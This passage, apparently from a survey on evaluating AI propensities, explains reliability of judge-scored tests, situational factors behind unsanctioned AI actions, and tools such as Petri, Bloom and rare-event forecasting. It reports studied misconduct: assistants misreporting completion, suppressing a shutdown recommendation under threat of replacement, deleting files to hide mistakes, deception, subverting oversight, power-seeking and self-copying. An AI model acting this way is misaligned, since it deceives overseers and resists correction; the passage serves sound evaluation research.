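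This interval is too wide to show whether the average ranks models reliably. The study therefore does not support approving a model on a composite score, although its data are also consistent with a coefficient of 0.8. The point estimate also varied with the data and method used. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 on the data before Gringras excluded faulty records. The projected 0.51 is based on the same estimate, so it is uncertain too. If the same increase in odds applied at both ends of the interval, the larger design could have a coefficient anywhere from 0 to about 0.96.

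The coefficient is imprecise despite the sixty thousand answers because it depends on the variance between models, and there were only five models. For five values from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Narrowing the interval would take more models, since more answers from the same ones would barely help. Estimates of a particular scaffold's effect don't have this problem. Gringras estimates that map-reduce lowered the pooled safety score of these six models by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

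### Why more scenarios cannot remove a judge's leanings

Suppose the judge in the office test counts "the draft is ready for review" as a claim that the job is finished, and assistant A uses that phrase more often than B does. A will then look worse than B in many scenarios, and running another hundred will repeat the error. A judge who read the phrase as a request for help might rate A above B.

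Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what this does to the coefficient. With n_s scenarios, n_j judges and n_r repeats, the error variance in a comparison of models is

σ_ms²/n_s + σ_mj²/n_j + σ_msj²/(n_s n_j) + σ_e²/(n_s n_j n_r)

The subscripts m, s and j stand for model, scenario and judge, and σ_e² is the variance between repeats. Adding scenarios shrinks every error term except σ_mj²/n_j, the interaction between model and judge. With a single judge, the coefficient therefore cannot exceed σ_m²/(σ_m² + σ_mj²), however many scenarios the evaluator adds.

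To measure this ceiling, Anand collected about 350,000 judgements of answer quality on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models on the panel. On the three other question sets, the current judges had ceilings between 0.829 and 0.929. The coefficient for a test scored by judges thus depends on which judges the evaluator would accept as substitutes.

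The number of questions still matters when more judges are added. A ceiling of 0.600 means odds of 1.5 per judge, so three judges would pass 0.80 if the number of questions were unlimited. With 30 questions, Anand calculates that reaching 0.80 would take 25 judges, because differences between questions then account for most of the permitted error.

Changing the judge's task can help more than enlarging the panel. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this part of the study covered only 11 systems. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a new bias that evaluators can balance out by presenting each pair in both orders. Carro and colleagues advise against using judges from the tested model's own family, but this removes a smaller problem. Anand attributes at most 4.8% of the interaction to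 judges favouring their own output.

These tests scored quality, and judges may agree more or less about conduct than about quality. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses a safety test in which three judges rated 141 responses from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated overall score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Messing's analysis does not include the interaction between judge and tested model, so it helps show how far a model's safety rate would shift with another judge, but not whether the ranking of models would change, which Anand's analysis addresses.

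An ordinary margin of error leaves out the variation between judges and prompts. In the safety test and a second application, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that included this variation. More data can make the problem worse, because the interval narrows around one judge's answer. In simulations based on comparisons between chatbots, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000.

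Published intervals can also leave out error that comes from the choice of scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate after Messing allowed for differences between scaffolds.

A panel of judges can also agree and still be wrong. Using article summaries that human experts had rated, Anand raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding judges and articles. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and the judges were not much better than chance at identifying the experts' top three systems. Evaluators therefore need some transcripts with known correct verdicts as well as a panel.

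### What to report about the conditions

A report should list every measurement condition and state how many versions the evaluator tried, how those were chosen and whether the claim extends beyond them. The office test used 12 scenarios, one instrument, one scaffold and one judge. Testing a single version doesn't show how much the result would vary with another, so the report should describe the effects of the instrument, scaffold and judge as unknown. Leaving these effects out of the margin of error treats them as zero.

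Some of these gaps take little work to fill. The evaluator has already saved 60 transcripts, and a second and third judge can score them without any new runs. Every judge should read every transcript. If one judge scored the spreadsheet tasks and another the data entry, she could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the judges or the tasks. Adding a second instrument or scaffold takes more work, and she can try it first on a few scenarios.

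The judge's version, its instructions and the order in which it saw any paired answers also matter. The report should also say whether the judge produced a new reply for each repeat. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent. Among the papers with judged comparisons that Anand audited, 91% named the judge, but only about 20% stated whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once.

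Evaluators should report results for each combination of conditions before any average. Gringras proposes a table for system cards with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each scaffold, and deliberately leaves out an overall score. The table should also show refusals and unusable answers, since their frequency can depend on the test. In Hung's study, 92.3% of answers were usable when the game described costs in words, compared with 71.9% when the model had to give an exchange rate.

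An evaluator who publishes a coefficient should also report its interval, the models compared and the number of conditions tested. For a single assistant tested in one way, a plain statement is more informative: "In 60 runs of 12 short office tasks with a missing input, using one scaffold and one judge, the assistant said it had completed the task six times. We have not tested other judges, scaffolds or ways of measuring misreporting."

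## Which features of a situation make a behaviour more likely?

The office assistant's 10% rate of misreporting is an average over one mix of situations. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of people's behaviour such averages explain. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty are poor predictors of particular acts. Measures of a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a given situation. In a study from the 1920s, for example, schoolchildren who cheated on one kind of test often behaved honestly in other settings.

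Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act depends too heavily on chance and circumstance to reveal a trait. People's behaviour and feelings were much more stable when he averaged them over many days. The formula for Cronbach's α shows why. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.3, the average over ten occasions correlates with the average over another ten at 10 × 0.3/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.81. But a stable average doesn't show which occasions brought out the behaviour.

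In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations is itself part of their personality. They described people by if-then patterns, such as "if other children tease him, then he lashes out". Their evidence included observations at a summer camp, where two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one mostly when peers teased him and the other mostly when adults warned him. Many children's patterns recurred over the summer.

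Two office assistants could both misreport in 10% of runs, one when nobody will review the work and the other when the deadline has passed. The average is enough to estimate the total number of false reports, provided the mix of situations stays the same. But a manager who wants to prevent them needs to know the if-then pattern, meaning which situations lead each assistant to misreport. Evaluators have an advantage over psychologists in finding these patterns, because they can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times and change one feature.

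### Looking for traits inside a model

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) applied a related framework in *From Representations to Behaviors*. The framework, by the psychologist David Funder, explains persons, situations and behaviours through one another. The trait an act expresses can vary with the situation. People can also express one trait through different acts, such as showing agreeableness by comforting a friend or accepting a compromise.

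For a language model, the researchers took the "person" to be a pattern in its internal activations. They studied one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and wrote 500 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one continued with a reaction typical of a high level of the trait and the other with one typical of a low level. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, to find features that responded mainly to one kind of reaction.

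The feature selected for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 high-trait sentences and 31 of the low-trait ones. After the sentences were rewritten with different words and grammar, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was evidently not just detecting particular words. The neuroticism feature was less robust, as the gap between its high-trait and low-trait counts fell from 274 to 151 after the rewriting.

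Artificially strengthening or weakening the selected features shifted the model's choices in the expected directions across a separate set of situations, while its answers stayed coherent. This is some evidence for a broad trait, since one internal change affected behaviour in many settings. However, a feature could be selected for producing a clear shift on just one probing question, and the experiment covered a single small model. Researchers would still have to vary the situation to learn how much these features influence behaviour when nobody manipulates them, and which situations activate them most.

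### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. Each of their 11 test environments gave the model an opportunity for one such action, though some environments were variations on the same story. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see and could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could classify a security alert as junk. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

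They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether the action would serve the model's goals:

- whether the system prompt gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted
- whether the model faced replacement or some other threat
- whether a human would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether humans could read its reasoning.

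The non-strategic factors were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label the model was told to put on its reasoning.

For each run, software chose each factor's value randomly and independently. Runs with a threat were therefore no more likely than other runs to include a goal conflict, so the researchers could estimate each factor's effect separately. A few factors did not fit some environments and stayed fixed there.

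The researchers focused on changes in behaviour because a model that resists shutdown in one carefully designed scenario may be reacting to a contrived prompt, which is also a problem in red-teaming. If the model resists less when they remove only the threat, a general tendency to preserve itself becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Working with odds ratios

The researchers summarised the results with a logistic regression:

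P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

P is the probability of the unsanctioned action, and b sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment. F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, and each function c gives the contribution of one factor. Rearranging the equation gives the odds, P/(1 − P), as exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)). Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds, so a given change in one factor multiplies them by the same amount, called the odds ratio, whatever the other factors are.

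Suppose a model takes an unsanctioned action in 2% of runs, so the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. A threat with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.0408 and the probability to 0.0408/1.0408, or about 3.9%. If a goal conflict then triples the odds to 0.1224, the probability rises to about 10.9%. If the initial probability were 50%, the same two changes would raise it to 67% and then 86%.

The threat therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the rate of the rare behaviour and 17 to the rate of the common one, although the odds ratio is the same for both. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when a behaviour is rare, but much larger when it is common. A profile should give the starting rate alongside any odds ratio. If the office assistant misreports in 2% of runs with a reviewer and 18% without one, the odds ratio is about 11.

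The equation also leaves out interactions between factors. If a threat mattered only when no human would review the work, a single odds ratio would overstate its effect in reviewed runs and understate it in unreviewed runs. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a few possible interactions involving whether the action would succeed and found none that were significant, but they did not search widely.

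An expanded version of the equation, with details specific to each environment, captured roughly half of the predictable variation in behaviour on average. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. These estimates came from 30 runs of each of a sample of configurations. The odds ratios are therefore more useful for showing which changes matter than for forecasting the exact rate in a particular configuration.

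### What moved the models

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers calculated how much each improved the regression's fit. If A is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and C the improvement from all 12, the strategic share is (A − B + C)/(2C). For example, if A were 60, B were 50 and C were 100, the strategic share would be 55%.

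Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, and their share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The share did not clearly rise or fall with model capability. The researchers found these figures hard to interpret, and the figures depend on how prominently each factor appeared. For example, several paragraphs of messages described a goal conflict, whereas a brief detail might be the only sign that an action would fail.

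Goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. The researchers also fitted a separate regression to each combination of model and environment to check whether each factor worked in the expected direction. Goal instructions and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a large effect. Threats and the privacy of the model's reasoning had less consistent effects, and human oversight was less consistent still. An evaluator building a new environment can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of a goal conflict's effect, but much less confident about its size.

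Whether the action would work made little difference to how often the models took it. This is some evidence that they were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences, since a model that withholds an email to keep someone uninformed should have less reason to do so if the message will get through anyway. But the models may not have realised that the action would fail, because the clue could be as subtle as a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the recipient later that day.

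Goal conflicts had a larger effect on more capable models, especially the Claude 4.5 family. Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asked an assistant to email a colleague and object to a purchase of computer chips. The judge counted not sending the email as unsanctioned, but these models often asked the user to confirm first, which may have been sensible. When the researchers excluded the four environments with the most debatable verdicts, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, although their direction remained about as consistent.

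Evidence about a single model can be limited. Claude Opus 4.5 took no unsanctioned action in nine of the 11 environments, so those nine can't show what would make it more likely to take one. Any claim about its sensitivity to goal conflicts depends on the other two environments.

Some factors had different effects on different developers' models. Extra irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. Minor changes in form, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, made practically no difference, while changes relevant to the task, such as making a security alert more or less theatrical, had large effects. This agrees with the writing-task experiments, in which changing the task affected choices far more than paraphrasing it.

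### Choosing a scenario because it worked

The researchers had to revise their first environments to get any unsanctioned behaviour to study, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. This risks circular analysis, in which researchers select test conditions because those conditions produced a result, then treat the result as evidence about its cause.

For example, an evaluator suspects that a threat of replacement makes the office assistant misreport. She writes 20 wordings of a scenario with such a threat, runs each 20 times, and keeps the one that produces the most false reports. Suppose the threat has no effect and the true rate is 5% for every wording. There is a 79% chance that at least one wording will produce three or more false reports, a rate of at least 15%. If she then removes the threat from that wording and runs it another 20 times, she can expect one false report on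 average, so the threat appears to have at least tripled the rate.

This is regression to the mean. The evaluator picked the winning wording partly because of lucky runs, and that luck would not have carried over to new runs even if she had kept the threat. She can correct for this by comparing new runs of both versions.

Fresh runs don't solve the problem if the wordings really differ. While revising the scenario, she might have added a line about proving one's worth that makes sense only alongside the threat. Removing the threat would then make the scenario less coherent, which could lower the rate even in an assistant with no tendency to preserve itself.

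To avoid exaggerating the effect of particular factors, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision to an environment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and looked for a higher average rate of the behaviour across all of them. They also registered their research questions in advance. These precautions were incomplete because some values of the factors came up more often than others. For example, three quarters of the runs had a goal conflict, so those runs influenced the revisions more, which may have made the effect of a conflict look larger. The researchers don't consider this a major problem.

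These precautions help show that a factor had an effect in the test environments, but not that it would have the same effect elsewhere. The models took an unsanctioned action in 21% of all runs, but we can infer little about ordinary use from this figure because the researchers designed the environments to produce such actions. Models may also be more inclined to play a role in contrived settings, and the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they might be in a test. Much of the behaviour was fairly mild, so the factors behind it might not explain more serious misconduct. The findings still give evaluators a reason to vary goals and instructions first in their own tests.

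### When too much is as bad as too little

The regression describes how situations change a model's behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead describe each task by how much of a propensity it calls for. In standard models of ability, more ability always improves the chance of success. With a propensity such as risk aversion, a model can fail by having too much or too little. Their bilogistic model therefore gives each task a band with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

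P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's level of the propensity, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first σ term becomes small when θ is too low, and the second when it is too high. The steepness of the curve is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the basic steepness and r is half the width of the band, so the curve is steeper for narrow bands. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability is close to one half at the limits.

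One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so success means choosing the $30 gamble. A very cautious model would take the certain $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500. On a scale from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, we get r = 2, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08, and the formula gives these probabilities:

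| Risk aversion θ | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −4 (beyond the risk-seeking end of the scale) | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

A success rate of 17% could come from a reckless or an overcautious model. Tasks with other bands can distinguish the two, so the estimate of θ is the value that makes the results across all tasks most probable. If a task has no upper limit, the second σ term becomes 1 and the formula becomes the standard ability curve.

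Without any prompt about risk, Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 1.10. When the researchers instructed models to adopt different levels of a propensity, the estimates usually tracked those levels closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity. But one estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68, with an uncertainty of about 393, so the results could not determine its level.

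The researchers tested whether propensities improve predictions by training software to forecast which questions a model would answer correctly. The basic version used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

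On 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, the basic version averaged about 0.68. Adding each question's band for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to speak beyond one's knowledge, raised the average by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models. They also tried six existing benchmarks that were not designed around propensities. Adding three propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the forecaster had not seen in training, with an improvement for ten of 12 models. When its training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

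These gains are small, and they don't directly test whether a measured propensity predicts conduct. The forecaster received the questions' bands rather than the model's own θ, and it predicted whether answers would be correct. The ultracrepidarianism band may have helped partly by marking which questions had no answer in the text.

### A battery built from bands

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 follows the bilogistic approach. Each item is meant to separate two neighbouring levels on the scale from −3 to +3. For example, on an item that separates +1 from +2, every model from −3 to +1 should choose the correct answer, while a model at +2 should choose the biased option. The range of levels that should answer correctly always extends to one end of the scale, so a single item can detect an excess in only one direction. An evaluator needs items for both directions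 to locate a model.

A second language model then estimated the band for every item from the written definitions, without seeing the intended band. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Exact matches ranged from 6.2% of psychopathy items to 62.1% of cooperativeness items.

An error of one level can greatly change the prediction for a single item. If the upper limit in the risk example were 2 instead of 1, the predicted success of a model with θ = 1 would rise from 54% to about 85%. Across the whole battery, deviations in the two directions largely cancelled out, which would help an evaluator who uses many varied items. But agreement between two language models working from the same definitions doesn't show that the bands are correct, and the team notes that no ground truth exists. The release also contains no estimate of any AI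 system's propensities, so the battery's predictive value is still unknown.

### Predicting the answers nobody has seen

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested more directly whether an observer who sees some of a model's answers about a case can predict its other answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. Nine models gave 16 responses to each case, consisting of three probability judgements and 13 decisions.

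The researchers assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a decision with two options, they used

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z))

where P is the probability of choosing an action such as screening the patient. The constants α and β determine how high the belief must be before the model acts, and how sharply its choices change around that point. The researchers estimated these constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from one group of responses and used it to predict the others.

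Suppose a model's answers imply that it sees a 15% chance that a patient has kidney disease. If it follows instructions consistently, it should screen the patient when told to screen at a probability of 10% or more, but not when the threshold is 20%. It should also accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because that bet breaks even at 10%, but decline it if the win is only four points, because the break-even probability is then 20%.

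For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of responses correctly and explained 60–90% of the variance. A more complicated version with two hidden numbers did no better. When the researchers estimated the constants without one way of framing the decision, one domain or both, the predictions still explained roughly 60–80% of the variance for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

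Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often requiring a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another form. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper compares in detail, showed little of this inconsistency and stayed closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

A single stated probability was almost as informative as all the other responses together. For the best models, it provided over 90% of the predictive performance. Personality questionnaires were much worse at predicting behaviour, perhaps because they ask for a general self-description, whereas a stated probability concerns the same patient as the decision that follows it.

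Smolin and Wilder then checked whether these beliefs belonged to the model as a whole or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, and drew five probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Responses from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions in another, but responses from the same line usually predicted them better. A profile of the model as a whole can therefore miss some of what determines a decision in a given conversation.

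The method worked partly because the researchers knew which feature of the situation should matter and could state it as a number. An evaluator studying misreporting has no equivalent of a 10% threshold, so she would first have to find out whether the assistant responds to review, deadlines or something else. She could then run a similar test by estimating the effects of review and deadlines from some of the office scenarios and predicting the false-report rates in the rest before running them.

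## How can behaviour too rare for ordinary tests be found and estimated?

If the office assistant deleted a file to hide its own mistake about once in every 100,000 jobs, the evaluator's 60 runs would almost certainly miss it, and 6,000 runs probably would too. A company that gave the assistant a million jobs a month would still lose about ten files each month. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, events that nobody observed during development can become prominent once a model is in wide use.

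One genuine transcript is enough to show that such behaviour can occur, and the evaluator can look for it wherever she thinks it is most likely. Estimating how often it will occur in use is harder, because she also needs to know how often users create the conditions for it.

Suppose her search finds a scenario in which the assistant has overwritten the only copy of a contract and its instructions say that a manager keeps a tally of errors. In fresh runs (the ones that led her to pick the scenario would overstate the rate), it deletes the file 40% of the time. If this situation arises in one job in 50,000, and the assistant deletes files in one in a million other jobs, the rate in use is

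0.40 × 1/50,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 9 in a million

At a law firm where the situation arises in one job in 500, the same assistant would delete about 800 files per million jobs. The 40% is correct for both companies, but calculating either company's deletion rate also requires knowing how often the situation arises there.

### Searching with Petri

Searching by hand is slow, so developers now use one model to test another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this, which works in four steps:

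1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a scenario and a strategy. In one example, the tester poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and leaves a file revealing that an update will make the assistant favour high-risk investments.
2. An auditor model sets up the scenario. It writes the target model's system prompt, invents tools, plays the user and makes up the tools' results.
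3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. After a refusal, it can roll the conversation back and try another approach, or write the opening of the target's next reply itself.
4. A judge model quotes the important passages, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Researchers read the transcripts that stand out.

Petri used 111 seed instructions to draw deception, subversion of oversight and other misconduct from a group of 14 models. A researcher still has to interpret each case. For example, some models tried to report their company to outsiders for dumping waste even when the documents said it was dumping only clean water. Anthropic takes this as support for the idea that models sometimes play the part a story seems to require.

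The auditor's persistence makes Petri good at finding misconduct, but it also keeps the scores from estimating how often misconduct happens in use. The scores are averages over scenarios, so they also depend on the mix of seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 seeds, calls the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores to compare models instead of reading them in absolute terms.

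Petri 2.0 also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting. With this classifier and more realistic seeds, most of the tested models remarked less often that they were in a test. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, probably because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. A lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that a model would behave better when it noticed the opportunity.

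Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over development of Petri in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The third version, which Anthropic released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change one without the other. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the standard auditor invents a new environment for each run, so two runs of the same scenario may differ in ways that affect the target's behaviour. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* helps with this by running the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with that product's own system prompt and tools.

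### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Once a search has found a behaviour, a researcher may want to know how widespread it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, which Petri's third version incorporates. The researcher describes one behaviour and supplies example transcripts if available. One agent interprets the description and works out how the behaviour might arise, and another writes many scenarios to bring it out. A third plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the target model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its turn limit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

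The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The scenarios aim to produce the behaviour, so this is still a rate under provocation. It also depends on which model runs the conversations. When the target had a planted habit of becoming steadily more peppy, its score differed from an ordinary model's by about six points with most models running the conversations, but by only one point with GPT-5.

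To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Opus and the humans agreed best on very low and very high scores, where agreement matters most for a threshold. However, the researchers had refined the judge's instructions in response to these models' mistakes. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any particular one.

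The same judge can also score the same transcript differently on a second pass. In Petri, two scorings of the same transcripts by the same judge typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini gave consistently lower scores.

### Planting a tendency for the auditor to find

Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so a low elicitation rate could mean a well-behaved model or a weak test. One way to check the test is to plant a tendency in a model and see whether the test detects it. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as forming emotional bonds with users. They hid these prompts from the model running the conversations and from the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart.

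For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom separated the ordinary model from the one altered by a planted instruction. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the instruction had made little difference for a test to find.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a pronounced tendency when the researcher describes it in advance. The experiment did not test the harder task of finding a tendency that nobody has described. Rare tendencies would also be harder to detect. If a quirk appeared in one conversation in 1,000 and the scenarios did not make it more likely, a test of 50 conversations would miss it 95% of the time.

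### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records two refused requests the same way, even though one might succeed on the next attempt and the other might fail a billion times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Bloom's elicitation rate instead describes a whole set of transcripts.

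A few queries can account for most of the risk. If one query in 100,000 has a 1% chance of eliciting a bad response and the rest each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected number of bad responses is about 0.0101, and 99% of that comes from the single query. As users send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Small probabilities also add up, since the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. For a million queries with a probability of one in a million each, that chance is 63%.

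The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which becomes a straight line on a suitable scale:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all queries that score above each of them.
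3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

One query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), so Q(n) serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.626 and −2.220. Fitting the line to these two points, instead of the usual ten, gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ψ(n) is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41, and Q(n) is about 1.7%.

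| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the evaluation) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the evaluation) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no bad response, but a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that produces a bad response about once in 60 attempts.

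### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. They used Gumbel forecasts based on samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For Claude models, these forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

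An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude would turn the 1.7% in the invented example into 0.03% or 83%. The method is therefore more useful as a warning that a failure is becoming plausible than as an estimate of its exact probability. It underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

In another experiment, closer to the question of propensity, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often prompts in the larger set would make the model favour the misaligned option, using evaluation sets in which none did. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the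 simpler method. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

The researchers tested the method on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require close to a billion queries. They expect it to work at larger scales but did not show this. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Real users may change their tactics after a refusal or put a new model to new uses, and the experiments did not test how well the forecast would perform in those cases.

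### What later work has changed

Most of the original experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full responses to every query took too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed to estimate the probability of harmful full responses directly. The paper shows the need for such estimates with Llama-3.1-8B, whose single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response.

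The researchers use importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They make the copy by adjusting the model's internal activations, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If 100 of 1,000 responses from the copy are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

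Rewording a request can also greatly change the probability that a model answers it. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but an innocuous rewording raised it to 19%. Evaluators therefore need estimates for many wordings before they can say how a model handles a request.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This supports using measured probabilities to learn about unseen queries, but the test was easy. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the measured set, and the random split put versions of the same request in both sets.

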